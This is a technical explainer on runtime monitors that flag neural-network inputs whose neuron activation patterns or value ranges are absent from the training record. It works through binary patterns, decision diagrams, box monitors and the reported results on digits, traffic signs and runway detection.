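# Runtime monitors that flag inputs with neuron activation patterns unseen in training

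## Activation patterns and the purpose of a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor for a neural network is a program that runs alongside the deployed network and raises an alarm about individual inputs. One family of monitors keeps a record of how the network's internal units responded to the training data, and flags a new input when the units respond in a way that is missing from the record. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a version that stores these responses as on-off patterns, with automated driving in mind. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, added a later, related monitor to a system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft.

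Engineers normally judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. They measure how well the network does on those examples and use the result to estimate how well it will do on others from the same source. After deployment, nobody controls where the inputs come from. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that a classifier must still output one of the classes it learned, so a picture of something else gets one of the familiar labels.

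A network's confidence is a weak safeguard. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a classifier that was trained on handwritten digits and then given 10,000 pictures of clothes. For around 4,000 of them, the classifier assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

Such mistakes are easy to count on a test set, where every image has a label, but images seen in operation have none. The same 2023 tutorial contrasts this with ordinary software, where a monitor can often read the true state of the system and check it against a rule. A car has no list of the pedestrians who are really there, so its monitor has to use indirect evidence: a second sensor, the laws of physics, the previous video frames, or the way the network arrived at its output. Activation monitors use the last of these, which is the only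 one peculiar to neural networks.

### A network of three neurons

A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

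Take a network whose input is a single number x. Its first layer has two neurons, a and b. Its second layer has one, c, whose output is also the output y of the whole network:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- c = max(0, a + 2b − 1)

For x = 3, a is 3, b is 0 and c is max(0, 3 + 0 − 1) = 2. Neurons a and c are on and b is off, so the activation pattern is 101. For x = −3, a is 0, b is 3 and c is max(0, 0 + 6 − 1) = 5, so the pattern is 011.

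Now keep the pattern fixed and let x vary. While the pattern stays at 101, b contributes nothing, a equals x, and the output is exactly x − 1. While it stays at 011, the output is exactly −2x − 1. Both are affine functions, meaning multiplication by fixed numbers plus a constant. The whole network comes down to four cases:

| Inputs | Pattern (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x > 1 | 101 | y = x − 1 |
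| 0 < x ≤ 1 | 100 | y = 0 |
| −0.5 ≤ x < 0 | 010 | y = 0 |
| x < −0.5 | 011 | y = −2x − 1 |

(At exactly x = 0 all three neurons are off, but a single point does not count as a region.)

Each row is a linear region, a set of inputs across which each ReLU in the network either stays on or stays off. The two middle rows have the same formula, but *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) counts such regions separately because their patterns differ.

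Larger networks work the same way, with matrices in place of single numbers. For a given pattern, applying ReLU to a layer is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix Ω that has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The layer then computes Ω(Wh + b), where h is the output of the previous layer, W holds the weights and b the biases. Composing the layers gives one affine map, y = Tx + t, where T is the product of all the ΩW matrices, with the last layer's matrix on the left. In the small network, pattern 101 leaves only the route through a, with slope 1 × 1 = 1, and pattern 011 leaves only the route through b, with slope 2 × (−1) = −2.

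The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues describe a construction with one input and four ReLUs per layer that has 4^L regions for L layers. Ten layers, or 40 neurons, already give over a million regions, and a training set of 60,000 images could fall in at most 60,000 of them. The construction uses weights chosen to make the count large, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. Still, requiring a new input to repeat a whole-network pattern from training is a very strict test.

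The 2018 monitor makes an easier check, using only the pattern of one layer near the output. The 2018 paper says that neurons there tend to represent high-level features of the image. A single layer's pattern carries less information than the whole network's. In the small network, c is on for both x = 3 and x = −3, but the output rises with x in the first case and falls twice as fast in the second, because the two inputs pass through different neurons in the first layer. Reading only the first layer also loses information, since x = 0.5 and x = 3 both give the pattern 10 there, although c is off for x = 0.5 and on for x = 3.

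### Train, record, compare

Building such a monitor takes three steps.

1. Engineers train the network in the usual way.
2. They run the training data through the finished network again and record the pattern that each example produces at the monitored layer. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka keep a separate record for each class and include only the examples that the network classified correctly.
3. In operation, the monitor reads the pattern of each new input and compares it with the record for the class that the network has just predicted. If the record holds nothing that matches, or nearly matches, the monitor raises an alarm.

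A monitor does not change the network's weights, so a team can add one to a network that somebody else trained, as long as the team can read that network's activations.

Suppose the training inputs for the small network were 0.5, 2 and 3, all of one class. A monitor that reads all three neurons records the patterns 100 and 101. The input −3 gives 011, which is new, so the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that reads only c records both "off" and "on", the only states c can have, so it will never raise an alarm.

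The input 7 is more than twice as large as any training input, but it gives 101 and passes even the full three-neuron check, because on-off bits don't record the size of a neuron's value. Henzinger and colleagues instead record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in training. A monitor of this kind would flag 7, since c reaches 6 and never exceeded 2 in training.

The system's designers decide what happens after an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues replace the predicted class with "do not know". In a car, the software that combines several sensors could give less weight to the result from the camera, which is one of the uses described in the 2018 paper.

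### False alarms and misses

A monitor raises a false alarm when it flags an input that was fine, and it misses when it fails to flag an input that deserved an alarm. Flagging nothing avoids all false alarms and flagging everything avoids all misses, so a monitor should be judged on both errors together. The usual false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor flags, where a familiar input is one from the same distribution as the training and test data.

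In their recent runway study, Dario and colleagues ran a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images, and it made an error on about 20% of them. Their activation monitor, which used recorded value ranges, correctly rejected 4.0% of the images and wrongly rejected another 6.6%. It therefore caught about a fifth of the errors, and most of its alarms were for images the detector had handled properly.

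They then added two more monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, and the other checked simple image statistics such as brightness. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors but also discarded good detections on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues judge this insufficient for deployment in a safety-critical system.

This study counted an alarm as false if the detector had found the runway correctly, whether or not the image was of a familiar kind. Other studies count an alarm as false if the image was familiar, even if the network got it wrong. Their false-alarm figures can't be compared directly with this study's, because the two definitions reflect different views of what an alarm means.

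### Three things an alarm might mean

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give an example that shows how the possible meanings differ. They brightened the test images for a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% when brightness was increased by a factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3, and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A monitor might raise an alarm on a photograph brightened by a factor of 2.

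The alarm might mean that the input is **a new kind of input**. The standard term is out-of-distribution, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines as coming from a distribution different from the training distribution. A picture of a dinosaur clearly fits this definition if the network has no dinosaur class, but it isn't clear whether a brightened picture of a cat does. The accuracy figures don't show how bright a photograph has to be before it counts as out-of-distribution, and Guérin and colleagues conclude that anyone who builds a test of this kind has to make a subjective choice.

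An alarm might instead mean **a wrong answer**. Under that reading, if the monitor flagged every photograph brightened by a factor of 2, four out of five alarms would be mistaken. The network also mislabels 6.3% of the untouched originals, which are as familiar as a test image can be. Guérin and colleagues measured the difference between these two meanings by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which separates new inputs from familiar ones without error. Even in the easiest case, where all the new inputs belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the trials. It did worse with altered images and with images manipulated to fool the network.

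The remaining reading is **a test result that does not carry over**. The test accuracy of 93.7% does not hold for brightened photographs. Accuracy is measured over a set of images, and a single wrong label is consistent with the test result because, at that accuracy, about six in every hundred labels are wrong. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that fits this reading, in which a set of inputs is out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on the set falls below a threshold chosen by the user. They note that it cannot apply to one input at a time.

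A change in how often alarms occur could be a useful sign that the data have shifted. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest that frequent unseen patterns may indicate to a development team that this has happened and that the network needs an update. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for detecting both unusual single inputs and shifts in the data as a whole, from a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse to the slow growth of plants around a farm robot.

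The monitor measures whether the network's internal response resembles the responses on record, which is none of the three. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of detectors that use a network's internal features. They trained a network on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance between features rated a random dog image as more unusual than a random image from the trained classes 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They did not test on-off patterns in that experiment, but the same problem applies, because two images with the same feature values also have the same on-off pattern.

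Dario and colleagues argue that an unusual internal response is also ambiguous, because the input may have been odd or the network may have misread an ordinary one. They therefore decline to call such monitors out-of-distribution detectors and want them scored on the errors they catch. That is a sensible rule for a runway detector, but it leaves open whether the same alarms could help someone who wants to know if a test result still holds.

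### Where the idea came from

Some of the confusion arises because the method draws on two fields, runtime verification and program analysis. Runtime verification checks a program while it runs to see whether its behaviour violates a stated property. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka place their monitor in this field, with the property being that each new pattern lies in or near the recorded set. The form of the record comes from program analysis, where the standard technique is abstraction, which replaces a large collection of values with a compact set that contains them all and usually some others. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) applies abstraction to neural networks.

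The other source of this approach is novelty detection in machine learning, whose aim Henzinger and colleagues adopt. They cite an earlier monitor by Bishop that used statistical likelihood to measure how new an input was, but object that calculating likelihood takes a lot of computation.

The two fields draw the boundary around normal values differently, as the 2023 tutorial explains. A statistical monitor might assume that a neuron's values follow a bell curve and reject anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would also exclude about 0.3% of the training data. An abstraction assumes nothing about how the values are spread and has to enclose every value recorded in training. It therefore never flags an example used to build it, but a single outlier among those examples can widen the boundary for all later inputs.

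## Recording binary patterns and checking new inputs against them

The 2018 monitor checks each new input against the record for the class that the network predicts, and it accepts near matches as well as exact ones. To allow for near matches, Cheng and colleagues enlarge each record before deployment by adding every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of positions in which two bit strings differ) of a pattern already in the record. They call this distance the radius γ and the enlarged record the "comfort zone" of the class.

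### Why each class has its own record

Suppose a monitor reads three neurons, and the record for the digit 3 contains only 110 while the record for the digit 8 contains only 001. A new image produces 001, but the network labels it a 3, which can happen because the label also depends on how large the neurons' values are. The monitor doesn't find 001 in the record for 3, so it raises an alarm. With one record for all classes, it would have found 001 and raised no alarm. The simplified version that Cheng and colleagues describe in their 2023 tutorial uses a single record, which makes it more lenient for the same training data.

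If a monitor keeps a separate record for each class, it builds each record only from that class's training examples. A class with few training images therefore has few recorded patterns, and ordinary images of that class are more likely to trigger alarms.

Leaving out misclassified training images keeps known mistakes from counting as normal. If the record for 9 included the pattern of a 4 that the network misread as a 9, the monitor would accept the next 4 misread in the same way. This rule can't have mattered much in the 2018 experiments. The digit network classified 99.34% of its training images correctly, so the rule removed only about 400 of 60,000, and the traffic-sign network classified 99.98% correctly, so it removed one in 5,000.

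### What the radius adds

Cheng and colleagues define the enlarged set one step at a time. The set for radius 0 contains just the recorded patterns. The set for radius 1 contains those plus every pattern that differs from one of them in exactly one bit, the set for radius 2 adds every pattern one bit away from the radius-1 set, and so on. They illustrate the first step with a record that contains the single pattern 001. Carrying their example on to larger radii gives this:

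| Radius | Accepted patterns | Number accepted (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | 1 |
| 1 | 001, 101, 011, 000 | 4 |
| 2 | all except 110 | 7 |
| 3 | all | 8 |

At radius 3 the monitor accepts every pattern and is useless, but three neurons is an extreme case. In a layer of 40 neurons, the size Cheng and colleagues monitored for handwritten digits, each pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and another 780 at distance 2. With about 6,000 training images per digit, the radius-2 record for one digit contains at most about 5 million patterns, or roughly one in 200,000 of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible patterns. Yet 99.4% of unseen digit images fall inside these records, as the results below show, so familiar images must produce only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

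Each switch between off and on counts as one difference toward the radius, however small the change in the neuron's value. All neurons count equally, whether or not the network's answer depends on them.

### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

A camera system in a car may process ten frames a second, so the check has to be quick. The 2018 monitor stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, because a plain list would be a poor way to store millions of them. Circuit designers adopted this data structure for handling large sets of bit strings. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, explains the version in common use.

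A decision diagram works like a flow chart. Each node stands for one bit of the pattern and has two outgoing arrows, one for 0 and one for 1. To check a new pattern, the monitor starts at the top node and follows the arrow that matches the pattern's bit at each node until it reaches one of two end points, "accept" or "reject".

A full chart of this kind would have seven nodes and eight end points for three bits, and over a trillion end points for 40 bits. Bryant gives rules for shrinking the chart without changing its answers. Two nodes merge if they read the same bit and their matching arrows lead to the same places. A node is removed if both its arrows lead to the same place, because its bit makes no difference there. Duplicate end points also merge. The bits must come in the same order along every path, and for a given order each set of patterns has exactly one fully reduced chart.

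The radius-1 record from the example, {001, 101, 011, 000}, reduces to four nodes:

| Node | Bit it reads | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | B | C |
| B | second | accept | D |
| C | second | D | reject |
| D | third | reject | accept |

For the pattern 101, the monitor goes from A to C to D and accepts. For 110, it goes from A to C and rejects without reading the third bit. Patterns that begin 01 and patterns that begin 10 share node D because both depend on the third bit in the same way. The original record, containing only 001, needs three nodes, so going from one pattern to four added one node.

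No path reads the same bit twice, so a lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron. With 40 neurons, it takes at most 40 steps, whether the record contains ten patterns or ten million. A larger radius therefore doesn't slow the monitor down. Lookups run in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

Memory is less predictable, because the size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it reads the bits. Bryant gives an example with n pairs of bits, in which the diagram accepts a string if both bits of at least one pair are 1. If the two bits of each pair are next to each other, the diagram needs 2n nodes. If the first bits of all the pairs come before all the second bits, it needs 2(2^n − 1). For 20 pairs, the first order needs 40 nodes and the second about 2.1 million. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the tutorial that engineers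 use heuristics to find a good order before they deploy the monitor, since finding the best one is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

For some sets of patterns, the diagram is enormous whatever order the neurons are in. The 2018 paper puts the practical limit at around 200 neurons, and its method monitors only a selection of the neurons in wider layers. The paper doesn't report how much memory the diagrams used or how long lookups took, so the case for their efficiency rests on general theory.

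### Adding all the neighbours at once

The diagram also gives a neat way to enlarge a record without listing the neighbours one by one. The operation is called existential quantification. Applied to one bit of a set, it returns every pattern that would belong to the set for at least one value of that bit. In Bryant's notation, if f is the function that returns 1 for members of the set, then

∃x f = f(x = 0) OR f(x = 1).

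The new set accepts a pattern if the original set accepts the same pattern with bit x set to 0 or with x set to 1, so the result no longer depends on x.

The set {001} again serves as the example, with a dash marking a bit that may have either value. Quantifying over the first bit gives –01, which stands for 001 and 101. Quantifying over the second gives 0–1 (001 and 011), and quantifying over the third gives 00– (000 and 001). The union of the three results, {001, 101, 011, 000}, is the radius-1 record. Each quantification allows one particular bit to flip, so the union allows any single bit to flip. Repeating the procedure on the new set gives the radius-2 record.

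For the 40-neuron digit network, increasing the radius by one takes 40 quantifications and 40 unions for each class. Reaching radius 2 for all ten digits takes 800 of each, and engineers do this work once, before deployment.

A later design, which Cheng and colleagues describe in the tutorial, replaces the diagram with an array of recorded patterns on a graphics processor and compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel. The processor applies XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two strings differ, and then counts the 1s. For 001 and 101, XOR gives 100, so the distance is 1. The work grows with the number of recorded patterns, which the diagram avoids. But the array gives the distance to the nearest recorded pattern, while the diagram gives only a yes or no, so a team using the array can change the radius without rebuilding anything.

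### Results on handwritten digits

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers. The first classifies images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. It begins with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input. The first layer has 40 filters and the second has 20, all 5 × 5. Each is followed by a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Next are four fully connected ReLU layers with 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, and then the ten outputs. The monitor tracks the 40 neurons in the last ReLU layer.

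The network classified 98.81% of the validation images correctly. The paper gives its monitoring results as percentages, namely the share of images that the monitor flagged and the share of flagged images that the network had got wrong. MNIST comes with 10,000 images for testing, and on 10,000 images the percentages turn into whole numbers, with 119 errors in all:

| Radius | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of alarms that are errors | Share of the 119 errors caught | Share of the 9,881 correct answers flagged |
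|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 (7.66%) | 82 | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 (2.01%) | 44 | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 (0.6%) | 19 | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are not in the paper, and they change how the results look. Cheng and colleagues draw attention to the bottom row, where the monitor raises no alarm for 99.4% of the images and nearly a third of its alarms are for real errors. That share is high, given that the network misclassified only 1.19% of all the images. But at radius 2 the monitor also misses 100 of the 119 errors. Among the images it accepts, the network is wrong 1.0% of the time, which is hardly better than with no monitor.

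At radius 0 (the top row), the monitor catches more than two thirds of the errors and the error rate among the accepted images falls to 0.4%, but it also flags about one correct answer in fourteen. Flagging 766 images at random would catch about nine errors, so an unseen pattern clearly helps predict whether the network is wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether it is a better predictor than the network's own confidence, because the paper doesn't compare the monitor with flagging the 766 images with the lowest predicted probability.

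Cheng and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2019 conference version that their monitors catch a significant portion of misclassifications with a small false-positive rate. Whether the digit results support this depends on which row of the table one reads. The 69% in the top row and the 0.4% in the bottom row belong to different monitors, and no single monitor achieves both.

All the images in this test were familiar inputs. If every flagged familiar input counts as a false alarm, even one the network misclassified, the false alarm rates are 7.66%, 2.01% and 0.6%. Cheng and colleagues open their paper with a picture of a scooter that a network classifies as a car, the kind of input the monitor is supposed to catch. Neither of their two experiments includes such an input, so their figures don't measure the detection rate for new kinds of input.

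### Results on traffic signs

The second network classifies photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark into 43 kinds of sign. Its two convolutional layers are the same sizes as the first network's, and each has batch normalization (a step that rescales values to a standard range during training). They are followed by two fully connected ReLU layers with 240 and 84 neurons, and then 43 outputs. The network classified 96.73% of the validation images correctly. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for one class, the stop sign, using the quarter of the 84 neurons in the last ReLU layer that had the most influence on the output.

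Here too the paper gives only percentages, and it doesn't say how many images they refer to. The arithmetic allows a good guess. The smallest number of images that reproduces all eight percentages is 240, and it does so exactly, apart from a rounding difference in the last digit. (A multiple such as 480 would fit too.) The counts in this table are an inference from that arithmetic:

| Radius | Share of images flagged | Share of alarms that are errors | Inferred: flagged, of 240 | Inferred: errors among them |
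|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 | 6 |

If the inference is right, the paper's most striking result, that more than half of all alarms are for genuine errors, is based on 6 images out of 11. One more or one fewer genuine error among the 11 would have made it 64% or 45%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83%.

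The trend is still encouraging. As the radius grows from 0 to 3, the number of correct answers the monitor flags falls from 71 to 5, and it loses only two of the errors it caught at radius 0. On the digits, the same kind of widening lost most of the caught errors. The paper's misclassification rate of 3.27% is for all 43 classes, so we can only estimate how many errors the network made on these 240 images. At that rate, it would have made about eight, and the monitor would have caught all of them at radius 0 and three quarters at radius 3. These catch rates are speculative because the network may well be better or worse at stop signs than at signs in general.

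It is also not entirely clear which errors the table counts. The monitor checks each image against the record for the class that the network predicts. It would therefore check a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit against a record for speed limits, which this test did not have. If Cheng and colleagues followed their own lookup rule, the errors in the table are other signs that the network classified as stop signs. Catching the more dangerous mistake, a stop sign that the network fails to recognise, would require monitors for the other 42 classes.

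### Choosing the radius

A record can be too fine or too coarse. At radius 0, the traffic-sign monitor flagged a third of the images, although the network was wrong on only about 3% overall. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a sign that the record was too fine. It had stored the patterns from particular training images and made no allowance for small variations. A record that is too coarse accepts nearly every pattern, so the monitor rarely raises an alarm. Increasing the radius makes the record coarser, and so does monitoring fewer neurons, because an unmonitored neuron can take any value without affecting the check.

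They choose the radius using a validation set of labelled images, which should resemble the images the network will meet in operation. They start at radius 0 and increase it step by step, each time counting how many images the monitor flags and how many of those the network misclassified. They aim for a radius at which a flagged image is likely to be misclassified, but the paper doesn't give a threshold for "likely". It discusses radius 2 for the digits, where the network still classifies two out of three flagged images correctly, and radius 3 for the stop sign.

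This aim doesn't account for the errors that the monitor misses. For the digits, every increase in the radius made the alarms more trustworthy but also let more errors through. Going from radius 0 to radius 1 removed 527 false alarms on correct answers but missed 38 more errors, which is about 14 false alarms removed for each additional missed error. Going from 1 to 2 removed 116 false alarms but missed 25 more errors, a ratio of fewer than 5 to 1. So a team that considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm should stop at radius 1, and a team that considers it twenty times as bad should not enlarge the record at all. In the stop-sign test, going from 1 to 2 removed 19 false alarms without missing any more errors, at least on the inferred counts.

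The best radius for one network also won't necessarily suit another. A radius of 2 on the 40 digit neurons lets up to one bit in twenty change, while a radius of 3 on the 21 traffic-sign neurons allows up to one in seven.

Cheng and colleagues report results on the same validation images they used to compare radii, which tends to make the chosen radius look better than it would on new images. The effect is probably small for the 10,000 digits, since they compared only three radii, but chance can affect the results more with 240 traffic signs.

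The percentages also apply only if nothing changes after deployment, according to a footnote in the paper, so they can be a baseline for detecting a shift in the data. A digit monitor at radius 2 should raise about six alarms per thousand images, and sixty would be suspicious. The 2018 experiments don't show how large a change in the images would cause such a jump.

### The front-car case study

The paper's third application is the closest to what Cheng and colleagues designed the monitor for. The task is to identify the vehicle directly in front of a car on a motorway. One component draws a box around each vehicle it detects, and another finds the lane markings. A neural network then uses the boxes and lane information to select the front car's box, or to indicate that there is no front car. Cheng and colleagues report that they tried the monitor on this system and set its coarseness with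 the validation method, but they give no numerical results, such as an alarm rate or a count of errors caught.

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, describe the same kind of network in more detail. It selects the vehicle that an adaptive cruise control should follow. The network has slots for up to ten boxes, and some are empty when fewer vehicles are in view, so it could mistakenly select a slot with no vehicle in it. Engineers can check for this mistake before deployment with the toolkit's formal verification, a mathematical check over a whole range of possible inputs. In the paper's safety argument, the monitor covers the period of operation.

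The toolkit paper doesn't report any monitoring results for the front-car network either. The public code for *nn-dependability-kit* includes worked examples of the monitor for the digits and the traffic signs, while its front-car example covers only formal verification.

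## Recording ranges of neuron values instead of on-off bits

An on-off bit is the same whether a neuron's value is 0.01 or 50. Box monitors keep information about the size of the values by storing each neuron's lowest and highest value from training. According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, two groups developed this idea independently at about the same time. One group wanted to make formal verification easier, while Henzinger and colleagues wanted to detect pictures of classes that a network had never learned.

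The name "box" comes from geometry. If the monitored layer has d neurons, each input produces a list of d values (its activation vector), which is a point in d-dimensional space. One range per neuron defines a rectangle for two neurons, an ordinary box for three, and a higher-dimensional box for more. For a 40-neuron layer like the one in the digit network, a box consists of 80 numbers (two bounds per neuron), regardless of how many training images it encloses. Ranges also work for any activation function, whereas on-off bits suit ReLU, which has a natural off state.

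### From training data to boxes

Henzinger and colleagues build the monitor class by class, in three steps:

1. They run the training data through the finished network and collect the activation vectors of the images that it correctly assigned to the class.
2. They group these vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters and tries to keep each point near the average of its cluster. Since k-means needs to know k in advance, they start with one cluster and keep adding more until the relative improvement in the total squared distance falls below a threshold τ. A smaller τ gives more clusters.
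3. They draw the tightest possible box around each cluster.

In operation, the monitor accepts an input if its vector lies in at least one box of the class that the network predicts.

Their worked example has two monitored neurons, two classes (here A and B) and nine training inputs. For simplicity, each class has a single cluster:

| Class | Activation vectors | Range of neuron 1 | Range of neuron 2 |
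|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

The paper also lists the inputs (x₁, x₂) that produced these vectors, and all nine fit the formulas

v₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) and v₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂),

so it is easy to try a new input. The input (0.3, 0.9) gives the vector (0.66, 0.63). Both values are too high for either box, and the monitor raises an alarm whichever class the network predicts. An on-off monitor would see the pattern 11 and accept it, because all four A inputs and two of the B inputs gave 11 in training.

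A box around four examples also leaves little room for ordinary variation, so a small change to a training input can put it outside the box. For example, the input (0.5, 0.7) is very close to the class A training input (0.5, 0.6), but it gives neuron values of (0.46, 0.57), and 0.57 exceeds the upper limit of 0.51 for neuron 2.

### Why one box is often too large

A box drawn around a set of points also covers any gaps between them. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem illustrate this in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* with five vectors. Three of them, (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), have low first values, and the other two, (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), have higher ones. The tightest single box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second. It contains the point (0.9, 0.9), although the nearest of the five vectors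 is 0.61 away, more than half the width of the box.

The first three vectors form one cluster and the last two form another. The first cluster's box spans 0.1 to 0.2 in the first dimension and 0.5 to 1.0 in the second, while the other cluster's box spans 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.3. Neither box contains (0.9, 0.9), and together they cover an eighth of the area of the single box. The reduction can be much greater in a real layer, since a box half as wide as another in each of 40 dimensions has about a trillionth of its volume.

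Wu, Falcone and Bensalem measure how much empty space clustering removes by cutting the large box into equal cells, with as many slices in each dimension as there are points, and counting the cells that the small boxes touch. In the example, the first small box touches four of the 5 × 5 = 25 cells and the second touches three, so the "clustering coverage" is 7/25, or 0.28. This overstates the area because a partly covered cell counts in full, but it still gives a usable number when a small box is flat in some dimension and has no volume.

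Using too many clusters can also make the monitor too strict. In the extreme case, every training vector gets its own box, each box shrinks to a point, and the monitor accepts only inputs whose neuron values exactly match a training vector.

### Boxes around the network's mistakes

For each class, the resolution-box monitor keeps one set of boxes around the vectors of training inputs that the network correctly assigned to the class, and another set around those it assigned to the class by mistake. The monitor accepts a new vector that lies only in "correct" boxes, outputs "uncertain" if the vector lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects any other vector.

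The paper's small example shows how this exposes a box that is too large. The network correctly assigns four inputs to class 1, with vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and wrongly assigns two more, with vectors (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct vectors would contain both mistakes, but with one box for the low pair and another for the high pair, they fall in the gap. If the boxes for correct and incorrect inputs still overlap however finely one clusters, the network itself may be failing to separate the two at that layer, and no choice of boxes will fix that.

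Wu, Falcone and Bensalem built 480 of these monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested the monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. At the output layer, the monitors rarely rejected a digit, but at most settings they also accepted many of the clothing pictures. Lowering τ reduced the number of clothing pictures accepted, and in most cases it didn't affect how many digits were accepted until τ was below about 0.1, so the boxes were usually much looser than necessary. The best τ varied from digit to digit, and for four of the ten digits τ made no difference, so the researchers recommend tuning it separately for each class.

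### Two bits per neuron

A monitor can also record roughly how large each neuron's value is without boxes, by using more bits per neuron. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses two bits per neuron instead of one. Three thresholds c₁ < c₂ < c₃ divide the neuron's values into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. The monitor joins the codes of all the neurons into one pattern and stores it in a decision diagram, as the 2018 monitor does.

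With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for both neurons, the same five vectors as before give the patterns 0010, 0011 (twice), 1000 and 1101. The point (0.9, 0.9), which the single box accepted, gives 1111 and triggers an alarm. This works without clustering because the patterns record which intervals occurred together.

On-off patterns and single boxes are special cases of this code. If c₁ is minus infinity and c₃ is infinity, only the codes 01 and 10 are possible, and they mean off and on. If c₁ is minus infinity and c₂ and c₃ are the lowest and highest training values, 10 means "within the range", and the record contains a single pattern, with 10 for every neuron.

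The extra bit makes near matches harder to define. The codes 01 and 10 differ in two bits even though they stand for neighbouring intervals, while 00 and 10 differ in only one bit even though the interval 01 lies between them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in the tutorial that Hamming distance no longer has a physical meaning here, so a Hamming radius is of little use. Cheng doesn't report a comparison between one bit and two.

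### Detecting classes the network never learned

Neither of the 2018 experiments included a new kind of input. Henzinger and colleagues included new kinds by training networks on only some of a dataset's classes and then testing them on all the classes. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs. For each dataset, they started with two known classes and added more, training a new network each time.

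They compared the boxes with the binary monitor from 2018 and with a confidence check, which flagged an input if the network's highest softmax probability (the share of the total assigned to its chosen class) was below 0.9 or 0.99. The confidence check did badly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. After training on three classes of clothing, the network gave most pictures of an unknown class a probability near 1 for one of the three, or split the probability between two of them, just as it did with familiar pictures. A confidence threshold is a simple box on the output layer, with a lower limit for the predicted class and no limits for the others. Combining it with the activation boxes brought no clear improvement.

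The paper reports these results as bar charts and counts an alarm as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, including when it misclassified an image from a known class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images of known classes ranged from 71% to 95%, so a large share of the inputs the monitor should flag could be ordinary errors rather than images of unknown classes. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem point out that this measure mixes the two, and they evaluate their own monitors separately for each class the network can predict.

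The boxes raised false alarms. In one version of the test, Henzinger and colleagues also added the test images of the known classes to the boxes, to imitate a monitor with so much data that its boxes have stopped growing. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because the monitor was then tested on those same images. But detection of new classes often barely changed, because the boxes had grown to contain thousands more familiar images without taking in many more unfamiliar ones.

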